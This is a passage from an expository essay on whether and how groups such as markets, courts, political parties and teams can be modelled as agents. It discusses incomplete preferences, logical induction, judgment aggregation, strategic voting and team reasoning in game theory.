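Another approach is to accept that a market has no utility function and ask what kind of preferences it does have. Financial markets generally have no representative agent, yet they are very hard to exploit. This conflicts with the common argument that any system without a utility function must be open to exploitation, because someone could charge it for a series of trades that leads back to where it started. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, explains how markets avoid this by comparing a market to a committee in which every member has a veto.

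Suppose John and David share a pizza, and they swap it for another only if both agree. Their utilities are:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

They will swap mushroom for pepperoni if someone offers it. They won't swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for mushroom, because David objects. They won't swap pepperoni and anchovy in either direction. So what they eat depends on what they start with. If they start with mushroom, they may end up with pepperoni, but if they start with anchovy, they keep it.

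Economists call such preferences incomplete. A utility function that gives equal utility to any two pizzas the pair won't swap can't describe these preferences. Mushroom and anchovy would have equal utility, as would anchovy and pepperoni, so mushroom and pepperoni would too, but the pair prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Still, nobody can exploit the pair. To exploit them, a dealer would have to lead them through a series of swaps back to their first pizza and charge them on the way. They accept a swap only if it makes both of them better off after paying, so they can't end up with the same pizza and less money.

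Wentworth argues that a market's behaviour similarly depends on who has become rich. Suppose Cleo sells her 50 loaves while the price is 2, and the price then returns to 1. She now has 100 and Dan still has wine worth 50, so together they will spend 60 per cent of their wealth on bread. Before the price rose they would have spent 50 per cent, so the market now behaves differently at the same prices. Cleo won't give Dan the money back, so the market stays in its new state, much as John and David stay with anchovy.

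He also shows that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences over finitely many options, provided they contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension, and for the pizzas it is two. If the members of a committee are themselves committees with vetoes, the whole is also a committee with vetoes, so groups and members can be objects of the same type, which helps when modelling several levels at once. However, the members an observer infers from behaviour need not exist, since one indecisive person could act exactly like John and David.

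### Contracts between the members

Four years later, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded Wentworth to change his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), the source of the pizza numbers, argues that members with vetoes would do better to sign a contract, and that the contract would give the group a utility function.

Suppose John and David expect that on 20 of the next 100 evenings they will have mushroom and be offered anchovy, and that on the other 80 they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With vetoes, they refuse every offer, so John's utilities total 20 × 2 + 80 × 1 = 120 and David's total 20 × 1 + 80 × 3 = 260. If both gave up their vetoes, they would eat anchovy on 20 evenings and pepperoni on 80. John would get 260, but David would get only 220, so he would not agree to this.

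They can solve this by drawing lots. John gives up his veto over anchovy for certain, and David gives up his veto over pepperoni with probability one quarter. They then expect anchovy on 20 + 60 = 80 evenings, as before, and pepperoni on the other 20. The contract in effect replaces 20 mushroom pizzas with 20 pepperoni pizzas, which both prefer. John now expects 140 and David 280. Whichever way the lots fall, a utility function can describe the pair's new preferences. If David keeps his veto, for example, anchovy and pepperoni can have equal utility and mushroom a lower one.

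The bread and wine market offers a similar opportunity. Suppose the price of bread is equally likely to double or to halve, and that Cleo and Dan each value income by its logarithm. Without a contract, Cleo's income will be 100 or 25 and Dan's will be 50 either way. If they first exchange half of what they own, each will have 75 or 37.5. With logarithmic utility, a higher product of the two possible incomes means a higher expected utility, so both prefer the exchange, because 75 × 37.5 is more than either 100 × 25 or 50 × 50. Their incomes will then be equal at any price, so their total demand will match that of a single representative who spends half her income on bread.

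The post, whose alternative title for economists is "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences", asks why those who think there is no representative agent aren't rich yet. If members could gain from a contract, someone could charge a fee for arranging it. The reasoning is persuasive for two people who trust each other, but the post itself lists several gaps. The argument assumes that members have the same beliefs about which offers will come, and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. Negotiations can also break down, and a member who loses a random draw under the contract has a reason to break his promise. The cost of arranging and enforcing contracts could explain why real markets have no representative agent and yet offer no easy profit.

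### One reasoner as a market of traders

So far the members' wealth has affected what the group does, but the group has had little effect on its members. In a betting market, each clearly affects the other. Suppose Ann and Bob, who disagreed about the railway station, each have 50 to bet. Ann gives the station a 0.9 probability of opening, so she bets 45 that it will open and 5 that it won't. Bob does the reverse. The bets total 50 on each side, so the market's probability is 0.5. If the station opens, those who bet on it share the whole pool of 100 in proportion to their stakes, so Ann receives 90 and Bob 10. On the next question, the market's probability will be a weighted average of theirs, with a weight of 0.9 on Ann's and 0.1 on Bob's.

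The bettors determine the price, and the price determines how much each gains or loses and so how much weight each will have later. The new weights are the ones Critch and Russell derived for a robot that serves two people with different beliefs, but here the betting produces them and no one has to design them.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a market to describe a single reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. If the reasoner gives a probability of 25 per cent to "this digit of π is a 7" for many distant digits, a trader can sell those shares for 25 cents each. About one in ten will pay out, so he gains about 15 cents per share on average. A reasoner meets the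 logical induction criterion if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably quickly makes unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. In this example, the price must approach 10 cents for the reasoner to meet the criterion.

Garrabrant and his co-authors also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It simulates more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and chooses each day's prices so that their combined trades can gain almost nothing. The reasoner as a whole has beliefs that none of the traders needs to have. However, Garrabrant and his co-authors point out that their algorithm does not make decisions. The whole fails Kulveit's same-type requirement because it has beliefs but no goals, and because it is a list of prices, whereas a trader is a rule for buying and selling.

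*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) comes closer to meeting it. Its agent faces a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. The agent contains many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent itself chooses an option and estimates the reward, so it is the same type of object as its hypotheses.

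The hypotheses compete in an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but no more than its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. Suppose the agent can take either a certain 0.6 or a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π (0 or 1), which it has no time to calculate. One hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.9, which is an overestimate. Another recommends the certain option and accurately promises 0.6. If the overestimating hypothesis starts with a wealth of 2, it wins the first auction, pays 0.9 and receives 0.5 on average, so it loses about 0.4 each time. After about four rounds it has only 0.5 left, and the accurate hypothesis outbids it. The accurate hypothesis pays 0.6 and gets 0.6 back, so it can keep winning indefinitely.

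A good hypothesis could also go bankrupt through bad luck, so the agent gives every hypothesis a small allowance in each round. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit, so it can always bid again eventually. But the allowances shrink over time, so testing bad hypotheses reduces the agent's average reward very little in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees some reward, it learns to get at least that much on average.

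The theory also handles choices whose value depends on what the agent does. Suppose one option pays 0.5 for certain, and a second pays 1 if the agent rejects it and 0 if the agent takes it. No agent can know the value of both options and always take the better one, because whichever it takes, the other is worth more. Taking the first makes the second worth 1, and taking the second makes it worth 0. In the auction, a hypothesis that promises 1 for the second option loses money whenever it wins, because the agent then takes that option and gets 0. A hypothesis that promises 0.5 for the first option always delivers it, so the agent settles on the first option. Models of groups and their members need a similar ability, because what the group will do depends on what its members expect it to do.

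But the hypotheses differ only in what they recommend and promise. They all gain wealth from the same reward, which the environment supplies, so they are like employees who disagree about how to make a profit but not about whether profit is the right goal. The model therefore cannot represent Ann and Bob's disagreement about whether a lively hotel would be good.

Kulveit likes market models because influence runs both ways in them, but he told Filan that he thinks trading alone is not expressive enough. One of his worries is that traders with less computing power can be outcompeted, whereas a good model of a group should allow for weaker members who keep some influence. Filan replied that the allowances in the bounded agents work a bit like welfare payments. The allowances keep every hypothesis in the auction, but they shrink over time, so a hypothesis that depends on them has less and less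 influence.

Kulveit's other objection is that members of real groups also make deals outside the market, which changes how the group behaves. John and David's contract, for example, gave them a utility function that their swaps alone had not. Filan added that people advise each other and form smaller groups within larger ones, while a trader can only place orders. Kulveit also wants to describe bad equilibria, such as people sabotaging themselves.

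The cult changes what its members want, and the models above also lack any way for a market to do this to its traders. A market in these models rewards or punishes traders only by changing how much money they have, so it could leave Ruth too poor to visit her family but could not make her prefer recruiting.

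## A court whose ruling most of its judges reject

Members of courts, committees and boards vote yes or no on questions, and rarely average probabilities or trade shares. The answers to some questions determine the answers to others. For example, a court that orders someone to pay must also give its reasons. A group that decides this way can contradict itself even when none of its members does.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he did something that such a contract forbids. If the judges are Gray, Hill and Irwin, their opinions are:

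| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | yes | no | no |
| Hill | no | yes | no |
| Irwin | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority answers are not. Most of the judges think there was a contract, most think the defendant's conduct was a breach, and most think he isn't liable. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox.

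The court can avoid contradicting itself by voting only on liability, in which case it finds the defendant not liable. Or it can use premise-based voting, which means voting on the contract and the breach and drawing the conclusion that follows. It then finds the defendant liable, although Gray and Hill both think he isn't.

With three premises, a group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. List and Pettit describe a company owned by its employees, who may give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each of three workers will support the purchase only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. One worker doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the guard would work, and the third thinks the loss of pay would be unbearable. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so under premise-based voting they give up the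 pay rise, although all three oppose doing so.

### Why changing the voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider any rule that turns the members' yes-or-no answers into answers for the group. The group's answers should be complete, so that the group accepts either each statement or its negation; consistent, so that it never accepts both; and deductively closed, so that it accepts every statement on the agenda that follows from those it has accepted.

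The theorem places three conditions on the rule itself. Universal domain requires it to work for every combination of members' answers, as long as each member's answers are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if members swap their sets of answers. Systematicity requires the group's view of a statement to depend only on the members' views of that statement, and in the same way for every statement. No rule meets all these requirements for a group of two or more people whose agenda includes two unrelated statements, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that claim.

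The court shows why. Gray and Irwin accept that there was a contract, Hill and Irwin that there was a breach, and Gray and Hill that the defendant is not liable. Each statement has two supporters. By anonymity it doesn't matter who they are, and by systematicity it doesn't matter which statement they support, so the court must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it hasn't accepted that the defendant is not liable, so completeness requires it to accept that he is. But his liability implies that there was a contract, which the court hasn't accepted.

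The same argument works for any larger odd number of judges. Judges can be added in pairs, one answering yes to everything and the other no, and the three statements will still have equal support. If the number is even, suppose half the judges think the defendant is liable and half think he isn't. The court must then accept both views or neither, which is impossible.

A group therefore has to give up at least one of the conditions. It could give up universal domain if its members' opinions lined up from left to right, so that on every question those who say yes are all on one side. With an odd number of members, the middle member then agrees with the majority on every question, so the majority's answers are as consistent as hers. The judges don't line up in this way. In the order Gray, Irwin, Hill, their answers about the contract and the breach fit the pattern, but on liability only Irwin,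 who is in the middle, says yes.

The group could also give up anonymity and let one member decide, or give up completeness and accept only statements with very broad support. List showed that if there are k questions, the group stays consistent when it accepts only answers that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. With three questions and nine judges, each accepted answer needs at least seven votes, so at most two judges oppose it. At most six judges therefore oppose at least one accepted answer, and at least three agree with all of them. Since each of those three judges holds consistent views, the accepted answers are consistent too. But a court that needs seven votes out of nine will often reach no decision.

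Premise-based voting gives up systematicity, because the court decides liability differently from the premises. This suits courts, since the law sets which questions come first. In other groups, members may disagree about what counts as a premise. For example, a worker who is sure that she doesn't want to lose her pay rise may treat that as a reason to doubt that the guard would work.

### Staying consistent over time

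Groups also face the problem when they vote on related questions months apart. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that promises in January to lower taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. Suppose the party refuses to borrow and has three factions of equal size. The first wants lower taxes, more defence spending and cuts elsewhere. The second would cut defence to fund lower taxes, and the third would raise taxes to fund defence. If the party follows the majority each time, it will promise lower taxes, more defence spending and no other cuts, which is impossible without borrowing.

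Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group that avows purposes will face this dilemma and must resolve it by making its judgments consistent as a whole. In September, the party must either accept cuts that most of its members oppose or break a promise. If it keeps its promises, its position depends on the order of the votes as well as its members' views. If it had first voted against other cuts and then for lower taxes, it would have had to reject more defence spending, even with the same members.

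The judges' opinions on liability also don't determine the court's ruling. Suppose a new judge who agrees with Gray on everything replaces Hill. The opinions on liability are still no, no and yes. But two judges now deny the breach, so premise-based voting reverses the ruling, and the court finds that the defendant isn't liable. List and Pettit see this as a reason to treat such a group as an agent with judgments of its own.

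However, an observer who knows the procedure and each judge's answer to every question can work out the ruling without ascribing any beliefs to the court. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, rejects the conclusion that group agency can't be reduced to the agency of individuals, and argues that this conclusion depends on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine the group's intentions. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of the argument and finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that theories of judgment aggregation are useful for designing institutions but don't establish that groups have minds.

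The objection is correct that a computable rule leads from the judges' votes to the ruling, but the party's case shows why an observer might still use the group-level description. If the party keeps its promises, the observer can read two announcements in September and predict that it will support cuts elsewhere. A pollster who asked the members about cuts would predict the opposite. To get the right answer from the members, he would need their views on all three questions, the order of the votes and the party's policy on keeping promises.

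Pettit's criteria for a group agent follow from this argument. In his 2003 essay, a group qualifies if it avows purposes and keeps its judgments consistent as a group, instead of leaving consistency to its members. List and Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency* adds standards of rationality. As far as possible, the group's beliefs must fit the facts, its attitudes must fit each other, and its actions must follow from its attitudes. A group that always adopts the views of a dictator or of its majority isn't an agent in its own right, because a description of the dictator or the majority would be just as adequate.

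These standards also exclude some trivial ascriptions of agency. *Two theories of group agency* (Strohmaier, 2019) gives the example of humanity, which one could describe as intending to raise the global temperature. That description would predict some of what humanity does, but people also close coal plants, which conflicts with the supposed intention. So humanity as a whole isn't rational enough to count as an agent with that goal.

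### Judges who vote for the ruling they want

Premise-based voting gives judges a reason to lie. Gray thinks there was a valid contract but that the defendant should go free. If she votes that there was no contract, only Irwin votes that there was one, and the defendant goes free. Hill can get the same result by denying the breach. Moen argues in *Redundant Group Agency* that this undermines the case for treating groups as agents, because the group may form false beliefs that an observer wouldn't expect it to hold.

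Suppose Gray and Hill each value the ruling they want at 10 and voting honestly at 1, while Irwin always votes honestly. The table gives Gray's payoff first, then Hill's.

| | Hill votes honestly | Hill denies the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Gray votes honestly | liable: 1, 1 | not liable: 11, 10 |
| Gray denies the contract | not liable: 10, 11 | not liable: 10, 10 |

Gray and Hill would each rather lie than lose, but each would prefer the other to lie. The game has two equilibria in which neither judge randomises, one where only Gray lies and one where only Hill does. In both, the court finds the defendant not liable, as it would have if the judges had voted only on liability. But if Gray lies, the court's official reason is that there was no contract, and if Hill lies, it is that there was no breach. So even an observer who knows what each judge wants can't predict which reason the court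 will give.

*Eliminating group agency* (Moen, 2023) concludes that strategic voting can make the group's method for staying consistent irrelevant, because what the members want then determines the group's attitudes. This is a problem for Pettit's criteria. If judges who disagree with the premise-based result vote against the premises, the ruling always matches the majority's view on liability, and the court no longer seems to have a view of its own.

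False reasons also affect later predictions. Suppose Gray lied, so the court is on record as finding no valid contract. The next month, the defendant returns to court over another clause of the same contract, and all three judges agree that he breached that clause. An observer who takes the record as the court's belief predicts that he will be found not liable. But Gray and Irwin both think the contract is valid, and if they vote honestly this time, the court finds him liable.

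If the court considered itself bound by its earlier finding, though, the observer would be right, and someone who relied on the judges' private opinions would be wrong. A group that sticks to its record can be easy to predict even if part of the record is false.

Moen's own example is a political party deciding whether to support limits on greenhouse gas emissions. All three members believe that emissions cause global warming, but only one thinks that warming would justify limits. The other two vote that emissions don't cause warming. The party thus denies something that every member believes and that the evidence clearly supports. The two would have won with honest votes, since they outvote their colleague on whether warming would justify limits. In Moen's view, they lie to guard against someone changing sides.

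An observer who expects the party to believe what the evidence supports will be surprised. Moen concludes that she should switch to what he calls the physical stance, which for a group means looking at its members. This differs from taking the physical stance towards a chess computer, because the observer still predicts behaviour from beliefs and goals, now those of the members. Moen proposes describing one level at a time, so when the observer turns to the members, the group is no longer described as an agent.

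But the observer could also improve her description of the party. If she supposes that it wants to avoid limits on emissions and tends to deny inconvenient facts, she can predict its vote without knowing anything about the members. People predict each other's behaviour in a similar way. Moen imagines a woman, Linda, who denies the evidence on warming because she doesn't want to consume less. He thinks she differs from the party because she contains no smaller agents with strategies of their own. Rovane (2014) rejects such a sharp contrast, arguing that the rational unity that makes something an agent can arise within parts of a human being as well as in groups. Even if Moen is right about Linda, the observer can predict denial from motive in both cases.

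Another of Moen's cases involves no lying, and I think it supports the group-level description. Suppose, for example, that an agency lets its engineers decide engineering questions and its lawyers decide legal ones. The engineers think a dam is unsafe but that the agency still needn't evacuate the valley. The lawyers think the dam is safe but that the agency would have to evacuate if it weren't. Everyone opposes evacuation, yet the agency adopts each team's view in its own field and concludes that it must evacuate. Moen argues that this may look inexplicable from outside. But anyone who had read the agency's two findings would expect it, while a survey of the staff about evacuation would be misleading.

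List and Pettit reply to the problem of lying by asking when honest voting is in each member's interest. According to Moen, they answer that the group must decide each question separately, and that extra support for a statement must never turn acceptance into rejection. If the judges care only about getting the questions of contract and breach right, premise-based voting gives them reason to be honest, because an honest vote on each premise can only help. It fails to do so if they care about liability, which the court doesn't decide by a separate vote.

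Voting directly on liability would remove Gray's reason to lie, but it wouldn't show why the court found the defendant not liable. The court could reject either premise and still be consistent. Moen argues that a group without reliable reasons for its decisions can't function as an agent, so List and Pettit can't rely on this solution.

List and Pettit also suggest making members care more about the reasons and less about the result, perhaps in a society where people admire honest voting and want to be admired. They admit that this is difficult. Moen objects that a theory meant to predict real groups then works only for idealised ones, although he doesn't claim that the intentional stance never works for groups. His objection seems weaker for courts than for parties, since judges have to defend their reasons in public and their training encourages them to care about the law. But a court that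 trains its judges to vote honestly is shaping what they want, much as the Army does with its cadets, and List and Pettit's theorem leaves this out because its rules take the members' answers as given. How well the court's record predicts its rulings will depend on how well that training works.

### Two committees with the same members

Strohmaier raises a different objection, which would apply even if everyone voted honestly. He contrasts two theories of how a group can have beliefs and intentions. According to interpretivism, which he attributes to Tollefsen and to List and Pettit, a group has an attitude if and only if an ideal observer could predict the group's behaviour by ascribing that attitude to it. Functionalism, as he uses the term, requires the group to have internal states with the right causes and effects. The belief that it is raining, for example, is a state that is produced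 by evidence of rain and, together with a wish to stay dry, leads to carrying an umbrella.

The theories differ only if interpretivists ignore what happens inside the group, so Strohmaier needs a boundary between the inside and outside of a group. He proposes that a member's act counts as the group's outward behaviour only if it involves something outside the group. When a library team puts books on shelves, the observer may use this as evidence of what the team wants, but may not use the team's discussion of where to put them, because that is internal.

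Suppose a philosophy department fills its committees by drawing names from an urn, and the same five people make up both the teaching committee and the public engagement committee. The teaching committee decides to hide alarm clocks around the department to disrupt lectures. An observer sees five people buying and hiding clocks, but can't tell from their behaviour which committee intended the prank.

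An interpretivist can answer that the committees would reveal the truth if someone asked, and that what they are disposed to do counts as well as what they actually do. Strohmaier therefore changes the example so that nobody can ask. Suppose each committee can dissolve itself or the other just by intending to. At a joint meeting, a member announces that if a coin lands heads, each committee intends to dissolve itself, and if it lands tails, the other. It lands heads, and both committees cease to exist. Before the toss, neither committee could have said what it would intend, and afterwards neither exists to answer. Yet the members know that each committee dissolved itself. Strohmaier concludes that the committees had different intentions with no difference in outward behaviour, so interpretivism must be false.

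Strohmaier considers several replies an interpretivist might make. One is that there was only one group, but he thinks the committees must be distinct because they had different duties. Another is that the committees had no intentions, but they are ordinary committees that meet List and Pettit's standards, and a theory that excluded them would leave very few group agents. Counting the meeting as outward behaviour would solve the problem, but interpretivism would then hardly differ from functionalism.

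The interpretivist could also say that there is no fact about which committee intended what. Strohmaier answers that the members were there and saw how the coin fell. The interpretivist's reply seems stronger than he allows. Everyone can agree on how the coin fell and what was announced, and still disagree about whether these facts amount to two different intentions. And someone who ascribes intentions in order to predict has no need to settle the matter, since neither committee will act again.

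The prank matters more for prediction. If the teaching committee planned it, an observer might expect more trouble from that committee's next meeting but not from the public engagement committee's. She could find out whether it did by reading the minutes. List and Pettit allow observers to use a group's internal workings as indirect evidence of how it will behave, so an interpretivist can read the minutes too. Under either theory, a modeller who already wants to describe the members would have little reason to ignore their discussions.

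Strohmaier suggests that a functionalist could tell the committees apart by how they represent themselves. An intention would belong to the teaching committee if it had the right causal connection to that committee's representation of itself. This representation could be the members' understanding of which committee they were deliberating for. He offers this only as a sketch, and accepts that a functionalist would need independent reasons for the requirement.

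The example is also a problem for formal models that define a group by its members. The logic of coalitions mentioned earlier represents a group's joint action as one action for each member, so it would treat the two committees as one coalition with one set of possible actions. A member can buy an alarm clock for either committee, so a model that distinguishes the committees must also represent which one she is acting for.

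## Two players who can reason as individuals or as a team

A member of both committees in the philosophy department can act for either committee or for herself. Theories of team reasoning bring this choice into game theory by letting a player decide either as an individual or as part of a group. The group isn't an extra player, so the impossible combinations that arose when the firm was listed alongside its employees don't occur.

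The main example is a game called Hi-Lo. Nina and Omar each choose High or Low without talking to each other. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ.

### Why best replies don't single out High

Suppose Nina thinks Omar will choose High with probability q. High is then worth 2q to her and Low is worth 1 − q, so she should choose High if q is above one third. But Omar's choice depends in the same way on what he expects her to do. Both choosing High is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Low, because a player who switched from Low alone would get 0 instead of 1. Even if both are perfectly rational and know this about each other, neither can work out that the other will choose High.

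Real people choose High without difficulty. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) mentions an experiment by Nicholas Bardsley in which 54 of 56 Dutch students chose High when it paid ten times as much as Low. In a second game, with payoffs in the ratio 10 to 9, 54 of the 56 again chose High.

Nina might reason that she knows nothing about Omar's choice, so she should set q at one half. High is then worth 1 and Low 0.5. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, object that Omar can follow the same argument. He would then choose High for certain, which contradicts Nina's starting assumption of one half.

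Assuming that the players care about each other doesn't help. Their payoffs are equal in every outcome, so Nina's stay the same however much weight she puts on Omar's. The two already share a utility function, which could equally be the pair's. So members can want exactly what is best for their group and still have no reason, in standard game theory, to do their part in bringing it about.

### Asking what "we" should do

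Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden separately developed the idea that a player can ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" If Nina asks the first question, she compares the four combinations of choices, sees that both choosing High is best for the pair, and so chooses High.

Gold and Sugden write this out as an argument. Its premises are common knowledge in the pair, meaning that both players know them, both know that both know them, and so on:

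1. Nina and Omar each identify with the pair, which means that they think of it as a single agent with a single objective.
2. Each wants the pair's payoff, U, to be as high as possible.
3. One combination of choices gives a higher U than any other.

Nina concludes that she should do her part in that combination. She doesn't need to predict Omar's choice first, so she avoids the circular reasoning.

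The group in this argument can have any number of members, and with one member the argument becomes ordinary individual reasoning. A person and a pair are therefore objects of the same type, as Kulveit requires. Economists often model someone who gives in to temptation as a series of momentary selves, each with its own preferences. Gold suggests in *Team Reasoning* that these selves can also reason as a team.

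The argument could also help us tell the two committees apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains that team reasoning lets us identify an intention to do one's part by the reasoning that led to it. If a member bought an alarm clock after asking what the teaching committee should do, she was acting for that committee. But Gold and Sugden define a group as a set of people, and the committees have the same members, so their argument helps only if the committees want different things.

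### When the other player may not be on the team

Now suppose Nina and Omar play a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives Nina's payoff first.

| | Omar cooperates | Omar defects |
|---|---|---|
| Nina cooperates | 3, 3 | −4, 4 |
| Nina defects | 4, −4 | 1, 1 |

As individuals, both defect, because each gets more by defecting whatever the other does. As a team, they would cooperate if U is the average of their payoffs, because that average is 3 when both cooperate, 1 when both defect and 0 when only one cooperates.

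But Nina may not know whether Omar is reasoning for the team. Bacharach compared the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit, because some players see a problem "for us" and others a problem "for me". In his model, each player independently sees a problem "for us" with probability w, and otherwise defects. A player who reasons for the team knows w but not how the other player sees the game, so she looks for the best instruction to give to whoever turns out to be reasoning for the team.

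If the instruction is to cooperate, both players follow it with probability w², which gives an average payoff of 3. Only one follows it with probability 2w(1 − w), which gives 0. Neither does with probability (1 − w)², which gives 1. The expected average is

3w² + (1 − w)² = 4w² − 2w + 1

Telling both players to defect gives an average payoff of 1 for certain. Telling both to cooperate is better when 4w² is greater than 2w, so w must be above one half. It gives 1.56 at w = 0.7 and 0.84 at w = 0.4. Telling just one player to cooperate gives 1 − w, which is always worse than telling both to defect.

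The model implies that a share w of players will cooperate in this game if w is above one half, and that nobody will if it is below one half. A cooperation rate of 30 per cent would therefore count against the model, at least if U is the average and team reasoners know w. Gold and Sugden report that 40 to 50 per cent of people typically cooperate when they play a prisoner's dilemma once, anonymously and for money. That doesn't refute the model, because the threshold depends on the payoffs. In the version Gold and Colman use, a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The average of these payoffs, 2.5, is higher than the 1 from mutual defection, so a team reasoner cooperates even if she is sure that the other player will defect.

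Team reasoning can therefore leave a player worse off. In the game with Omar, if w is 0.7, Nina expects 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.9 for herself when she cooperates, although she could guarantee 1 by defecting. Bacharach accepts this because Nina is pursuing the team's payoff. Sugden doesn't accept it, and in his version people reason as a team only for mutual benefit and only when they have reason to believe that the others will do the same.

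Sugden later widened his theory to cover any convention that gives everyone more than they could guarantee themselves by acting alone. Gold and Colman point out that the theory then allows both players choosing Low as a solution to Hi-Lo, so it no longer explains why people choose High.

### One level at a time

Gold and Sugden argue that when Nina makes a choice, she can reason as an individual or as a member of the team but not as both, because working out how to achieve a goal presupposes an agent whose goal it is. She may feel pulled in both directions, but she can't use this kind of reasoning to decide between them. The model thus includes goals for the pair and for each player, but it explains any single choice by either the pair's goals or the player's own.

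This gives a partial answer to the supermarket problem, where an observer predicted a price cut from the chain's goals and a delay from the manager's. If the manager reasons as the chain with probability w, he cuts prices with probability w. The observer doesn't have to decide which description to revise, since each is right some of the time. But the model cannot represent a manager who cuts half the prices because he weighs the chain's goals against his own.

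The model also allows that the cult may have taught Ruth to ask every evening what the cult should do, without changing how she values an evening with her family, which she still rates at 10. She would then recruit as reliably as before, and the model would still include preferences of her own that she no longer acts on. A mountain rescue volunteer also reasons for his team during a search, but he goes back to reasoning for himself when it ends. The share of decisions a member makes as an individual might therefore measure how much agency she has kept. But if Ruth never reasons for herself, her choices provide no evidence that she still rates an evening with her family at 10.

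To use the model, the observer needs to know w. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a theory of rational choice should also determine whether the individual or the group ought to act. Gold and Colman doubt that reasoning about means and ends can determine this, because one has to judge the options by somebody's goals. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, if w is 0.7 and Nina judges by her own payoff, she should reason as an individual, since defecting gives her 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1. If she judges by the pair's average, she should reason for the team. Appealing to morality instead would turn a theory of rational choice into a theory of moral choice.

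Bacharach treated w as a matter of psychology. He suggested that people tend to think "we" when they notice that everyone could do better than in some equilibrium, and that the risk of a double-cross discourages them from doing so. People can also change how others see a situation, for example by asking "Would you like to dance?" This is a small part of the downward relation, and it doesn't yet explain how an established group, such as a cult or an army, keeps its members thinking "we" for years.

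### Whether the payoffs do all the work

The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can only come from "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". On his view, payoffs already include everything a player cares about. If Nina cooperates, her real payoffs must differ from those in the table, and the modeller should correct the table.

Gold and Sugden reply that the table shows what Nina wants when she acts as an individual, and that she may want something else as a member of a pair. They also show that to predict cooperation, the modeller has to change who is acting as well as what they want. If we only replace each player's payoff with the pair's average, both players get 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 otherwise. This is a game of Hi-Lo, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

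The reply is convincing for perfectly rational players. It matters less to an observer willing to assume that players reason somewhat imperfectly, because many simple theories of imperfect reasoning also predict that they choose High in Hi-Lo.

*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, a paper from 2020, raises a different difficulty.

The paper argues that team reasoning is too general, because a suitable choice of U can justify any Pareto-optimal combination, meaning one where no other combination is better for one player without being worse for the other. For example, if U gives Omar's payoff a weight of 0.9 and Nina's a weight of 0.1, the team's best plan is for Nina to cooperate while Omar defects. That plan gives 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.2, compared with 3 if both cooperate.

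A modeller therefore has to fix U before she sees what the players do. According to Gold, Bacharach hypothesised that people who know only the payoffs will build fairness into U. The problem does not arise in Hi-Lo, because whatever is better for one player is better for the other.

### What experiments have found

Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence for team reasoning. As Gold explains, people who identify with a group also tend to like its members more and to expect more cooperation from them, and either effect could explain why they cooperate. Hi-Lo is also a poor test, because nearly everyone already chooses High and team spirit has little room to raise that share.

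The main rival explanation is cognitive hierarchy theory. In its simplest version, some players choose at random, others give the best reply to random players, others give the best reply to those, and so on. It predicts that players will choose High in Hi-Lo, since High is the best reply to a random choice.

The theories predict different choices in a modified game. Two players each see four cards, three marked 10 and one marked 9, and they win the number on a card only if both pick that card. They can't tell the three 10s apart, and the computer shuffles the cards separately for each player. If both pick a 10, they match one time in three, for an expected payoff of 3.3. If both pick the 9, they get 9, so a team reasoner picks the 9. A player who expects the other to pick at random does better with a 10, which has an expected payoff of 10/4 = 2.5, compared with 9/4 = 2.25 for the 9.

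Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, gave 632 students ten sets of cards online. They tried to make half the students feel like a group by matching partners on nationality and politics, having them count words like "we" and "our" in a text, and giving each pair a shared lottery. This had no detectable effect on how close students felt to their partners, or on their choices. These students averaged 4.8 choices out of ten that fitted team reasoning, and the others averaged 4.9. But students who felt closer to their partners made more such choices (the correlation was 0.18), and closeness accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation.

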